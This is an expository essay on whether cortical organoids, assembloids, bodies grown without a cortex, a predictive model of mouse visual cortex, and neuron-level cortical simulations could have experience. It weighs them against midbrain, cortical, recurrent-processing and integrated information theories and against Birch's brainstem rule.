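Unlike the cortex that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy, a cortical organoid was never part of a working brain. It is a pea-sized clump of tissue that researchers grow by turning human stem cells into the kinds of cell that make up the cortex, and it has no brainstem. Some biotech founders reportedly want to make human bodies with a brainstem but no cortex, to supply organs or replace ageing bodies. Both groups could be right that the result would feel nothing, because experience may need both the cortex and the brainstem. But each group is relying on the missing part being essential, and in each case there is a serious theory on which it isn't.

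### What organoids do

Organoids let scientists experiment on human tissue without using a person or an animal. Birch hopes they will replace many animal experiments, so he doesn't want to be more cautious about them than the evidence requires. He doesn't think their small size rules out sentience. Some organoids have about a million neurons, as many as a bee, and researchers hope to reach ten million. He gives more weight to the fact that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting the samples might be sentient. Organoids in a dish also lack blood flow and, as far as he knows, never go through cycles of sleep and waking.

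A 2019 experiment by Trujillo and colleagues made him less relaxed. They kept cortical organoids alive for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. The organoids were silent for long periods and then fired in short, synchronised bursts. Over the months the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular. The brain activity of premature babies changes in a broadly similar way. The researchers trained a statistical model only on EEG features from premature babies to estimate developmental age, then applied it to the organoids. For organoids older than 25 weeks, it estimated age better than chance, with a moderate correlation between estimated and real ages.

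This doesn't mean the organoids' activity was the same as a baby's. The model used features that change with age, and very different things can share some of those. A program trained to estimate children's ages from their heights would also tend to give higher ages to older saplings. The organoids contained only cortical tissue and were far smaller than a baby's brain. It is also unclear whether very premature babies have experiences, so even a perfect match would not show whether the organoids do.

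Trujillo's group also found that the phase of slow rhythms in the organoids shaped faster ones. According to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*, drugs that interfered with glutamate and GABA signalling showed that both were involved. The rhythms therefore came from a working network rather than from cells firing together by chance. But slow and fast rhythms are also linked in sleeping brains, so the link is weak evidence of experience.

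### Joining organoids together

An organoid without a brainstem may soon gain one, because researchers can now fuse organoids that resemble different regions into larger structures called assembloids. *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems* lists some that join thalamus to cortex, some that join cortex to spinal cord and muscle and make the muscle contract, and one that reproduces a sensory pathway in four parts. On a thalamocortical account, joining thalamus to cortex matters most, because it could recreate the loops that experience depends on.

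Other groups have added tissue that matters more to midbrain theorists. In *Cortical‐Hypothalamic Assembloids Uncover the Cortical Regulation of Hypothalamic Responses to Fatty Acid*, researchers made the cortical cells light-sensitive and fused them with an organoid modelled on the hypothalamus. A month later, shining blue light on the cortical side produced electrical responses in the hypothalamic cells. *Organoids in Cancer Research and Regenerative Medicine* describes a joined midbrain and hindbrain organoid that researchers used to study Parkinson's disease.

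In *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems*, Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues (2025) combined cortical tissue, midbrain and hindbrain tissue, and the cells that form blood vessels. They grew the three parts separately, fused them on day 20 and kept them until day 60. They then compared the organoid's gene activity with that of human embryos about four to six weeks after conception, and found that cells from the organoid fell into 80 per cent of the embryonic cell groups. The comparison shows that many of the right kinds of cell were present, but not that they had formed a brainstem that could sustain wakefulness.

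### Human cortex in a mouse

Researchers can also connect an organoid to a working brainstem by putting it in an animal. In 2022 one group transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, but rat neurons mature faster than human ones and had already made many of the available connections. Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* describes how Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford removed this competition by deleting a gene that mouse embryos need to form a cortex and hippocampus. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The researchers put four organoids of about 100,000 neurons each into the empty space, and within a few months these had grown to roughly four million neurons, with fibres reaching as far as the spinal column. Scans showed coordinated activity across the human tissue. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse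 cortex* (2026) reports that the group then used the mice to study how a lack of oxygen affects developing human tissue.

It is unclear how much the human and mouse cells influence each other. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says the study documents the connections well but doesn't establish that they work as a circuit. The human tissue was still immature, and its activity resembled that of a developing brain.

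Birch regards animals with transplanted organoids as clearly sentient, because the host animal is. The host's sentience is less obvious in these mice, which have almost no cortex of their own. On a midbrain account, they could feel things before the transplant, but on a cortical account they may have felt nothing. In that case, the human tissue might give them experience if it matures far enough. Watching the mice is unlikely to settle the matter. *Life without Cortex* reports that mutant mice without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex can escape predators, hunt and find their way through a labyrinth, although they take about three times as long to learn.

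### Bodies without a cortex

In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (MIT Technology Review, March 2025), Carsten Charlesworth, Hank Greely and Hiromitsu Nakauchi propose using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", human or animal bodies that could not be conscious or perceive anything. They suggest using bodyoids for research, organ transplants and, in the case of animals, meat. They also say the ethical concerns are substantial, especially for human bodyoids.

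A year later R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, announced that it had raised money to make monkey "organ sacks" to replace laboratory animals. Mullin (2026) reports in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, published in Wired, that the sacks would contain all the usual organs except a brain. Co-founder Alice Gilman said the long-term goal was to make human versions as a source of tissues and organs. A week later MIT Technology Review reported that another founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies for people.

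R3's website now says that the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture, does not produce the large structures described in the press, and does not work with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that this statement does not address whether the reports were accurate. So there is good evidence that people have proposed such bodies, but no evidence that anyone has made one.

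The word "brainless" obscures how much of the brain the clones would keep, which is the detail that matters most. Greely told Wired that people would be "pretty comfortable" thinking that an entity with no brain at all couldn't feel pain. On all five of Birch's positions, R1 to R5, such an entity couldn't. But Scientific American reports that it isn't clear how much brain the clones would have, only that they would lack a cortex. Keeping the brainstem would be practical because it controls breathing and heartbeat, and a body without one would need machines to keep it going, as a brain-dead patient does.

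If the body kept its whole brainstem, Greely's reassurance would no longer apply. It might cry, startle and perhaps smile, as children with hydranencephaly do, and midbrain theorists would take that behaviour as a sign of feeling. A founder who took their theories seriously might try to keep only the lowest part of the brainstem, which drives breathing, and leave out the midbrain, the hypothalamus and as much of the arousal system as possible. It is unclear whether a body could develop normally that way.

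### The brainstem rule

Birch proposed the brainstem rule to mark a point at which researchers should stop being confident that an organoid feels nothing. Under the rule, an organoid of any size becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. The organoid can grow the brainstem itself or send nerve fibres into one from elsewhere, such as a mouse's. Anything that does the same job, including an artificial device, also counts.

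Birch included artificial equivalents because engineers may one day build a brainstem for patients whose own is beyond repair, and such a patient would obviously be a sentience candidate. Such a brainstem is a long way off, but a small device that regulates an organoid in the same way could come much sooner, and he doesn't want a laboratory to escape the rule by using electronics instead of cells.

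Rival theorists need to agree on very little to accept the rule. A midbrain theorist will think an organoid with a working brainstem is probably sentient. A cortical theorist can think it probably isn't and still accept the rule, because a system needs only one serious theory in its favour to be a candidate. Both sides already agree that people whose brainstem has permanently stopped working are no longer sentient. Doctors rely on that agreement when they take organs from brain-dead donors.

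However, the rule is a different claim from the agreement about brain death, which is that a human being without a working brainstem is not sentient. Under the rule, an organoid with a working brainstem is a candidate. This is a sufficient condition, so it implies nothing about organoids that have no brainstem. Birch says explicitly that the condition isn't necessary, and that other theories may provide other reasons to treat an organoid as a candidate.

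Birch does cite the missing brainstem when he argues that current organoids are not candidates, but that is a separate argument, and the comparison with brain death only partly supports it. A person who loses the brainstem also loses coordinated activity across the cortex, whereas organoids produce synchronised bursts without ever having had a brainstem. In dishes of cortical neurons, a drug that imitates an arousal chemical can even break up the sleep-like rhythm. Birch's conclusion still seems reasonable for the organoids he was writing about, which were immature and had no blood supply. It would be much less secure for a large, mature organoid that a laboratory kept active without a brainstem.

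### Why the theories change places

Cortical theorists are usually more sceptical than subcortical theorists about consciousness in animals, but they are less sceptical about it in organoids, because laboratories most often grow cortical tissue.

| System | Concern on cortical theories | Concern on midbrain theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bee | Little | Serious, if part of its brain does the midbrain's job |
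| Cortical organoid | Some | Almost none |
| Human body with a brainstem but no cortex | Little | Serious |
| Human body with no brain | None | None |

The reversal is clearest for the theories that Birch places in R2. Some of their supporters think that the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex have properties that make consciousness possible. That view counts against sentience in fish, but a human organoid may contain such cells. Kshirsagar and colleagues found a marker of deep-layer neurons in their organoids. These cells aren't enough for dendritic integration theory, which also requires the higher-order thalamus. R1 gives less reason for concern than R2, even though the tissue is human, because it ties sentience to complex operations of the prefrontal cortex that no organoid is known to perform.

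The theory that attributes sentience to the fewest animals is therefore not a safe choice for a researcher. Someone who dismisses pain in fish because they have no cortex gives up the easiest reason for dismissing it in a dish of human cortex.

### Too lax or too strict?

A cortical theorist could object that the rule leaves out the organoids that matter most. Suppose a laboratory keeps a large cortical organoid active with a steady supply of drugs or electrical pulses. The organoid never sleeps or wakes, and nothing regulates its arousal, so it doesn't meet the condition. But its cells may be exchanging feedback in the way Victor Lamme thinks is sufficient for seeing. Some organoids have already grown optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop, so an organoid could plausibly receive visual input.

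The rule could also miss a case that worries midbrain theorists. On Merker's account, the mechanism that matters combines needs, targets and actions. An assembloid might contain a crude version of it without developing sleep-wake cycles. Birch can answer both complaints by saying that he never meant the rule to cover every case. That is a fair defence, but it means that a laboratory can't use the rule to show that a brain model has no experience.

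By contrast, Matthias Michel told Scientific American that even seeing a dim light would require "something like the cortex". If he is right, an organoid with a brainstem and little other tissue feels nothing, and scientists following the rule would protect it needlessly. Sleep-wake cycles are also weak evidence of experience, since patients in a vegetative state have them and many researchers think those patients feel nothing. But Birch needs Michel to concede only that he might be wrong, which is a small concession given how little anyone knows about the midbrain.

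Another objection is that an organoid isn't an animal and only animals can be sentient. Birch accepts the second claim as a starting assumption but not as a fixed rule. Doctors have good evidence that destroying the brainstem ends sentience, but nobody has comparable evidence that removing the body would end it if the brainstem kept working. Birch also doesn't accept the argument that an organoid can't suffer because it has no body to injure. People feel pain in limbs they have lost, so the brain's pain pathways can be active without any signal from the body part that seems to hurt. If an organoid developed such pathways, they might become active unpredictably.

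The most practical objection is that the rule could make organoid research so difficult that scientists go back to experimenting on mice and other animals that nearly everyone agrees are sentient. Birch takes this seriously, and his proposals don't automatically ban research on an organoid because it is a candidate. One option is to ban only the types of organoid that qualify, much as British law allows research on human embryos only up to 14 days. The other is to require the kind of ethical review that British scientists already need for animal experiments, in which they would have to explain why an organoid without a brainstem wouldn't do. He would also consider banning some animal experiments where an organoid could replace them with less harm.

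## A predictive model of the mouse visual cortex

In April 2025 a group led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias published a computer model that takes in a video and predicts how thousands of neurons in a particular mouse's visual cortex would respond to it. The group calls the model a "digital twin". It covers tissue that hot-zone theorists tie closely to experience, and it has no thalamus, midbrain or brainstem.

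### What goes in and what comes out

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still while a microscope tracked a protein that glows when a neuron is active. According to Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, the mice watched clips from action films such as *Mad Max* because movement excites their visual system. The recordings covered layers 2 to 5 of the primary visual cortex and up to five higher visual areas around it. They included only excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire.

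The model has four modules:

1. The perspective module uses the position of the pupil to work out where the eye is pointing. It then traces rays of light between the eye and the screen to calculate what reaches the retina.
2. The modulation module receives the mouse's running speed, the width of its pupil and how fast that width is changing. It turns these into eight numbers that stand for the animal's state.
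3. The core extracts visual features from recent frames of the video. A recurrent stage then combines them with the animal's state and with its own results from the previous frame.
4. The read-out module picks one location in the image for each neuron and combines the core's 512 features at that location into a prediction.

The last step is a short formula:

response = exp(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂ + *b*)

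The *h* values are the features at the neuron's location, and the *w* values and *b* are numbers the model has learned for that neuron.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They could then freeze it and fit the other modules to a new mouse. With under 30 minutes of data from that mouse, the model was as accurate as one trained from scratch on more than an hour of data.

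They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation any model could reach given how noisy the neurons are, so a perfect model would score 1. One mouse came from MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. For that mouse, the model's score for a typical neuron was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the session. The model was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still images, flashing dots and drifting patterns. For neurons with a strong preference for lines at one angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically off by 4 degrees.

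### Prediction without synapses

Wang and colleagues' model is predictive. They adjusted its parameters until its output matched the recordings, whereas a mechanistic simulation would calculate each neuron's activity from the signals it received through modelled synapses.

The read-out formula calculates each neuron's response without using the response of any other neuron. Deleting half the predicted neurons would therefore leave the responses of the rest unchanged, whereas in a mouse the remaining neurons would lose much of their input.

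The model does contain some information about the wiring. Wang and colleagues could use a neuron's 512 learned weights to tell which of four visual areas it came from 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Other MICrONS studies used the weights to help predict which neurons were connected. But the model doesn't send signals along these connections when it runs.

Anyone looking for experience in the model should therefore look in the core, where the features interact, not among the predicted neurons. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented moving patterns to the model and compared the responses at each stage with recordings from mice. The recurrent stage most resembled the primary visual cortex, with an average similarity of 0.53 on four standard measures, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the layers before it. The read-out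 units fell into sharply separate groups, whereas in the cortex one kind of response shades into the next. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin".

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examined several such models, also found that their accuracy doesn't fully describe what happens inside them. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model shares whatever in the cortex produces experience. It isn't evidence against this, though, since a network trained to imitate the cortex might arrive at some of the same processes.

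### Newer models

In 2026 much of the same group published a larger model, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), using recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The model can predict neural activity from video, from other neurons or from the previous second of activity. It can also infer the mouse's running speed and the state of its pupil from neural activity. More data kept improving it, but making it larger hardly helped beyond 80 million parameters.

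OmniMouse predicts better than earlier specialised models, but on Lamme's theory it gives less cause for concern than the 2025 model because it is a transformer that passes each two-second chunk of data forward through its layers without sending anything back. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) models macaque visual areas with a convolutional network, which also normally runs only forward.

OmniMouse could become more worrying in one respect if a laboratory kept feeding its forecasts back in as the next input. When it forecasts activity, the recorded activity of some neurons affects its predictions for others. With this feedback, the predicted neurons would start to influence one another, which they never do in the 2025 model.

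### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme's theory comes closest to saying that a visual cortex can see by itself. It starts from the timing of brain activity. *Measuring unconscious cognition* recounts that Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema combined 48 studies of how quickly different areas respond to a sudden image. A wave of activity starts at the back of the cortex and reaches most areas, including the prefrontal cortex, within about 150 milliseconds. Each cell has only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, roughly the gap between two of its spikes, so the front of the wave can contain almost no feedback.

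During this forward sweep, cells pick out features such as the angle of a line, and even whether there is a face. Feedback and sideways signals come only afterwards. In Mudrik and colleagues' comparison of theories, Lamme sorts visual processing by whether it is recurrent and by how far it spreads:

| | Within the visual areas | Reaching the frontal lobes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Extracts features, without experience | Can prepare or hold back an action, without experience |
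| Recurrent | Seeing | Seeing, and knowing that one sees |

Most theorists accept three of these boxes. The dispute is over recurrent activity that stays within the visual areas, which workspace and higher-order theorists don't consider enough for experience.

Some of Lamme's evidence comes from masking. If a second image follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, people often don't see the first one. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives his explanation that the first image still causes a forward sweep, but the sweep from the second image suppresses the feedback. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, reports that masking and light anaesthesia both abolish the late response in the monkey primary visual cortex that separates a textured square from its textured background. The cells still respond to the small lines that make up the texture.

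Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues used the Kanizsa figure, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them seem to lie beneath a bright triangle that isn't there. They hid the figure either by masking it or by using the attentional blink, in which people miss a second target because they are still dealing with the first. Masking disrupted the brain signal related to the illusory triangle, but the attentional blink left the signal in place even though people failed to report the figure.

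Lamme concludes that inattentive people still see the triangle but can't access what they see. He makes a similar argument about change blindness, in which people shown two arrays of objects often miss that one object has changed. If a cue marks that object's position after the first array disappears but before the second appears, they can usually tell that it changed. He infers that they saw the first array in detail and that the second overwrote their memory of it.

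A workspace theorist can accept all these results and call the unattended triangle "preconscious", ready to become conscious but not yet felt. The brain signals would be the same either way. Lamme concedes that the debate becomes "almost a matter of taste", depending on one's criterion for consciousness. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* raises a sharper objection, that it is hard to test whether recurrence is sufficient for experience, though there is strong evidence that it may be necessary. If neither a person's report nor their performance can show that experience is absent, the only remaining sign of it is the recurrence itself.

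Other critics doubt that feedback is even necessary. *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt the back of the brain at different moments. The researchers expected late pulses to interfere most with conscious detection, but detection depended more on early activity. Lamme's defenders can reply that early pulses matter because they also prevent later feedback, but this doesn't explain why late pulses mattered less than expected.

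*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* goes further and argues that forward processing in layer 4 of the primary visual cortex reflects visual experience, while feedback reflects thinking about that experience. This is a minority view, as *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* notes that most theories treat feedback as essential and purely forward processing as unconscious. But if the minority view is right, removing the feedback from a model would not remove the risk that it has experience.

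Lamme's evidence, like the other evidence for the hot zone, comes from brains with a thalamus and a brainstem, so it doesn't test whether recurrence in isolated visual areas would be enough for experience.

### Recurrence in the code

The core of the 2025 model is recurrent in the programmer's sense. About thirty times a second, its units update a stored memory using the new visual features, the animal's state and one another's results from the previous frame. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates each time, control how much of the memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Each unit also receives signals from neighbouring locations in the image, which looks a little like the sideways exchange within a visual area that Lamme's theory includes.

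The resemblance is weaker than it first appears, because the recurrent stage comes after the stage that extracts the visual features and sends nothing back to it. The model also has no earlier and later areas that could exchange signals, since neurons in the primary visual cortex and in the higher areas all take their input from the same 512 features.

The model could hardly have learned Lamme's sequence of forward sweep and feedback from its training data, either. For most of the mice, the microscope scanned each neuron 6.3 times a second, or about once every 160 milliseconds. In primates, the whole forward sweep and the first feedback would fit into roughly one such gap. The model's loops may mostly retain information from the last few moments of the film.

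Wang and colleagues have released a version that runs on a single graphics card or, more slowly, on an ordinary processor. Its recurrent stage includes an attention mechanism, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another in one step. "Attention" here is an engineering term and has little to do with a mouse paying attention. This long-range influence helps group lines into a figure, so this version is slightly closer to what Lamme has in mind.

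Other models have feedback that fits his description much better. Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026), in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, built a network with three groups of units, which represent the primary visual cortex and two later areas. Each group receives signals from the group before it, the group after it and itself. They trained the network to predict the next frame of a film, and each later group to predict the activity of the group before it. Some of the network's responses depended on feedback as responses in the real primary visual cortex do.

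That network had 939 active units after training. According to *A Deeper Look*, Lamme's hypothesis is that any system is conscious if it feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Taken literally, this means that 939 units are enough for visual experience. Lamme knows the problem, and the full title of his *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) mentions how to deal with panpsychism, the view that experience is nearly everywhere.

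A more plausible reading is that recurrence matters because of what it does. In Mudrik and colleagues' comparison, Lamme's stated commitment is to functions, such as grouping features and separating figures from their background, that "happen to be" carried out by recurrent interactions in most brains. This reading avoids attributing sight to every loop, but it makes the model harder to dismiss. It would then matter whether the core organises a scene into objects. A laboratory could test this by showing it Lamme's textured squares and checking whether the core treats the square differently from its background. If it did, it would be less reassuring that its loops are in the wrong place. A network with no loops that did the same thing might also be a worry.

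### The verdict under each account

On posterior accounts, the model probably has no experience. It has no interacting neurons, no feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones, and no known ability to organise a scene as the cortex does. The missing brainstem adds little to this verdict if it is only a power cable, since the model imitates an active cortex without one. The reasoning is least secure where it assumes that the core's loops are the wrong kind, because Lamme's theory doesn't specify how much recurrence is enough or exactly where it must occur. But a reading loose enough to include this core would also include the similar networks that have run in phone keyboards and translation software for years. It's hard to count that reading as a serious account. (Integrated information theory judges the computer's hardware and not the program.)

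The case that the model lacks experience is easier to make under frontal theories. Stanislas Dehaene thinks a machine could in principle have a global workspace, so being software doesn't rule one out, but this model has nothing that resembles one. Its features are available to every read-out at once, which is a kind of broadcasting, but nothing competes for a limited space, and no read-out uses what it receives to remember, decide or act. Higher-order theories also require the system to monitor its own signals. The model's gates are a possible problem here, because controlling how much of a signal gets through could be taken for a very simple judgement of its reliability. Proponents of the less demanding versions of the theory need to explain why it isn't one. They can fairly say that Wang and colleagues trained the gates to improve predictions, not to represent whether a signal reflects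 something real.

Thalamocortical accounts also imply that the model has no experience, because it contains no higher-order thalamus and no neurons that receive different inputs at their top and base. But it does contain something like the multiplication by which context amplifies a cell's response in dendritic integration theory. The mouse's running and pupil size help set gates that multiply the signals the recurrent units pass on. If the theory were about a kind of computation rather than a kind of cell, the model would come uncomfortably close to satisfying it. But the model also lacks the theory's loop through the thalamus, so it still seems right to conclude that it has no experience.

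The midbrain account provides the strongest grounds for concluding that the model has no experience. When a mouse becomes alert, its arousal system changes the activity of its cortex and also tends to widen its pupils. The model receives a camera's measurement of the pupil, but nothing in the model produces or regulates alertness. If someone enters the pupil size of a frightened mouse, the model will output roughly what that mouse's visual neurons would do, with no fear involved. Wang and colleagues found that removing the modulation module made the predictions only 2.8 per cent less accurate.

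The perspective module slightly resembles what Bjorn Merker's theory describes, since it places an eye and a screen in the same space and corrects for the eye's movements. But it has no needs to satisfy and no actions to choose between, and the verdict depends on that. Suppose a laboratory connected the model to a simulated body that had to find food and avoid danger, and took the pupil size and running speed from that body's condition rather than from a recording of a mouse. The model would then be part of a larger system with needs and choices, and a midbrain theorist would have to judge that system instead.

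## A neuron-by-neuron simulation of the visual cortex

Mechanistic simulations, unlike the predictive model of the mouse visual cortex, contain neurons that send signals to one another. On some theories, this brings them closer to having experience. They simulate the cortex without a brainstem, but artificial input makes the simulated tissue behave as if it were awake. Whether they could have experience depends largely on what that input replaces.

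### From part of one area to the whole cortex

In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues published a model of part of the mouse primary visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Such networks easily fall silent or fire out of control, and the modellers had to tune this one largely by hand. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from the Allen Institute in Seattle. Its tuning is automatic and takes about six and a half hours on one graphics card. The model covers a cylinder of cortex 0.8 millimetres across, with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. Once tuned, it runs faster than real time.

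Its visual input comes from 17,400 units that represent the lateral geniculate nucleus. They use fixed filters to turn an image into spikes, and the simulated cortex sends nothing back to them.

The cortical neurons are point neurons, without branches. In simplified form, the computer updates each one every simulated millisecond like this:

*v*(next) = *α* × *v*(now) + input − *s*

The voltage *v* is 0 at rest and 1 at the threshold for firing, *α* is the fraction of the voltage that doesn't leak away, and *s* is 1 if the cell has just fired and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.9, a cell at 0.8 that receives an input of 0.3 rises to 1.02 and fires. If its next input is 0.1, its voltage drops to about 0.02. Its spike becomes part of the input to other cells.

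Each neuron therefore affects the others. Ito and colleagues silenced about 1 per cent of the network, the inhibitory neurons with the strongest outgoing connections. Firing increased widely, and the remaining neurons became less selective for the angle of a line. Removing neurons from the predictive model would have had no such effect.

Ito and colleagues trained the model to match recordings from mice shown a grey screen or drifting stripes. On natural images, which it had not seen in training, its similarity score for firing rates was 0.65, against 0.24 for the untrained network. But when they removed the biological limits on connection strengths, the trained network matched the recordings about as well but had different wiring rules. Realistic activity is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way the cortex does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and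 colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for models that reproduce the internal causes as well as the output, at some chosen level of detail.

The largest detailed simulation covers the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. A Japanese and American team ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments and that Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. An Allen Institute animation shows the simulated cortex at rest.

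So far the simulation is more an achievement in computing than a tested model of a mouse. Arkhipov himself said that being able to run it doesn't make it complete or accurate. It has no detailed sensory input, its connections can't change with experience, and it leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals through which much of the arousal system acts.

### The background drive

A piece of cortex in a living brain receives much of its input from outside that piece. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* reports that nothing fired when modellers first ran a simulation of 4.2 million neurons from the part of a rat's cortex that deals with touch. They estimated that for every synapse in the model, about two were missing because the rest of the brain was not simulated.

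The modellers made up for this with a randomly fluctuating input to every cell. When they used the same input everywhere, some groups of neurons became very active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts, so they had to set the input separately for each layer and for excitatory and inhibitory cells. The model's responses to touch best matched those of anaesthetised animals when the settings produced low background noise and firing rates, and those of awake animals when both were higher.

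Ito and colleagues use a simpler method. They connect every neuron to four of 100 generators, each of which produces spikes at random about 250 times a second, so a neuron receives roughly 1,000 background spikes a second whatever is on the screen. They first set the strength of these connections so that each type of cell fired spontaneously at its natural rate, then let training adjust them. They say the background spikes represent possible input from the rest of the brain, which would include other cortical areas, the thalamus and the brainstem.

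### "There is no brainstem in the model"

The argument that such a model has no experience because it has no brainstem needs three premises:

1. The model has no brainstem.
2. Nothing else in the model does the brainstem's job.
3. Nothing has experience without a brainstem or something that does its job.

The first premise is true of all these cortical simulations. The other two depend on what the brainstem's job is.

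If the job is to keep the cortex active, as cortical theorists think, the third premise is plausible, since it says only that an inactive cortex feels nothing. But the second is probably false, because the modellers added the background drive to keep the cortex active. The drive is a crude substitute, because random spikes only add to a cell's other inputs, whereas arousal chemicals change how the cell responds to them. However, the modellers also fit the network to recordings from awake mice, so its connection strengths may already include some of those chemicals' effects, and some of these might remain even with the drive switched off.

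If the job is to weigh an animal's needs against one another and make its situation feel good or bad, as Merker or Solms thinks, then the second premise is true. A generator that fires at random doesn't register hunger or danger, and its rate doesn't respond to the simulated cortex. But on this reading, only someone who already accepts a midbrain account has much reason to believe the third premise.

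The argument works only if the brainstem is constitutive of experience, which is what the two sides disagree about. It sounds convincing because each premise is plausible on one of these readings. Evidence from coma can't settle the disagreement, because a brainstem stroke also takes away the cortex's normal activity, which the drive restores in the model.

The model doesn't meet the condition in Birch's brainstem rule, because a fixed drive does not regulate arousal or produce cycles of sleep and waking. But Birch never meant the rule to rule out experience in every system that fails it, so it doesn't fix the argument.

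### Why integrated information theory looks at the hardware

Integrated information theory is also reassuring, but for a different reason. According to the theory, experience belongs to a physical system whose parts affect one another as a unified whole. The amount of experience depends on how much of this cause-and-effect structure would be lost if the system were divided. A program describes what physical parts do but isn't another physical part, so under the theory, whether the simulation has experience depends on the chips running it.

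A network of two units shows the difference. Units A and B can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state through its own wire. If A is on and B is off, they will certainly have swapped states at the next moment. Now cut the wire from A to B and replace its signal with a coin toss. The chance of reaching that next state falls from 1 to ½, which is a loss of

log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting the other wire does the same damage. Under the theory, a system's score depends on its least damaging cut, so the pair scores 1 in this simplified calculation. If the only wire ran from A to B, the score would be 0, because B would have no influence on A and cutting in that direction would change nothing. A network that only passes signals forward scores 0 for the same reason.

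An ordinary computer can simulate the pair with three memory cells:

| Step | What the computer does | Direction of influence | Cost of the least damaging cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies B's cell into a spare cell | B to spare | 0 |
| 2 | Copies A's cell into B's cell | A to B | 0 |
| 3 | Copies the spare cell into A's cell | Spare to A | 0 |

After three steps, A and B have swapped states, as the wired pair would have. But at each step the influence between cells ran in only one direction, so there was always a cut that removed none of it. The computer reproduces the pair's behavior without having two parts that act on each other at the same time.

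One objection is that A and B do affect each other if we treat the three steps as one. The theory allows longer steps and larger units, but it requires the larger units to be integrated themselves. Graham Findlay and colleagues applied the full calculation to a small but complete computer simulating another network. They concluded that the computer lacked the network's cause-and-effect structure, although the two were functionally equivalent.

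Tononi and Koch infer that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would have almost no experience. Parts of the chip might have a tiny amount, whether the computer was simulating a cortex or calculating a payroll. On their theory, the choice of which brain regions to leave out of a program makes no difference to whether the computer has experience.

The hardware, on the other hand, could make a large difference. If engineers built a chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron and connected the circuits as neurons are connected, it might have much more experience than the same model in software. The early visual areas would be especially worrying, because Haun and Tononi think that grids of neighbouring cells produce the experience of space. Keeping the chip's activity low might not help, because under the theory silent neurons can contribute as long as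 they are able to fire. The label "neuromorphic", used for brain-inspired chips, doesn't reliably identify hardware of this kind, since many such chips share one circuit among hundreds of simulated neurons.

### Can a program have experience at all?

Functionalists think the wired pair and the program could be equivalent in every way that matters. In one of their main arguments, David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying they see red as vividly as ever. If their experience were fading, they would be badly wrong about their own mind while still reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds that implausible, and concludes that experience depends on how the parts are organised, not on what they are made of.

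This is a good argument against the view that only living cells can have experience. It is weaker as an argument about Fugaku, because each replacement device is a separate physical part that acts directly on its neighbours, like a circuit on the brain-like chip. Chalmers would answer that the states of a simulated brain still affect one another inside the computer, even if only through the processor. Defenders of integrated information theory deny that such indirect influence is enough for experience, and accept that experience could fade without any change in what the person says. The toy network illustrates this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

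In one biological objection, John Searle argued that a simulated brain needn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. These analogies can't settle the dispute, which is about whether experience is more like rain or more like addition.
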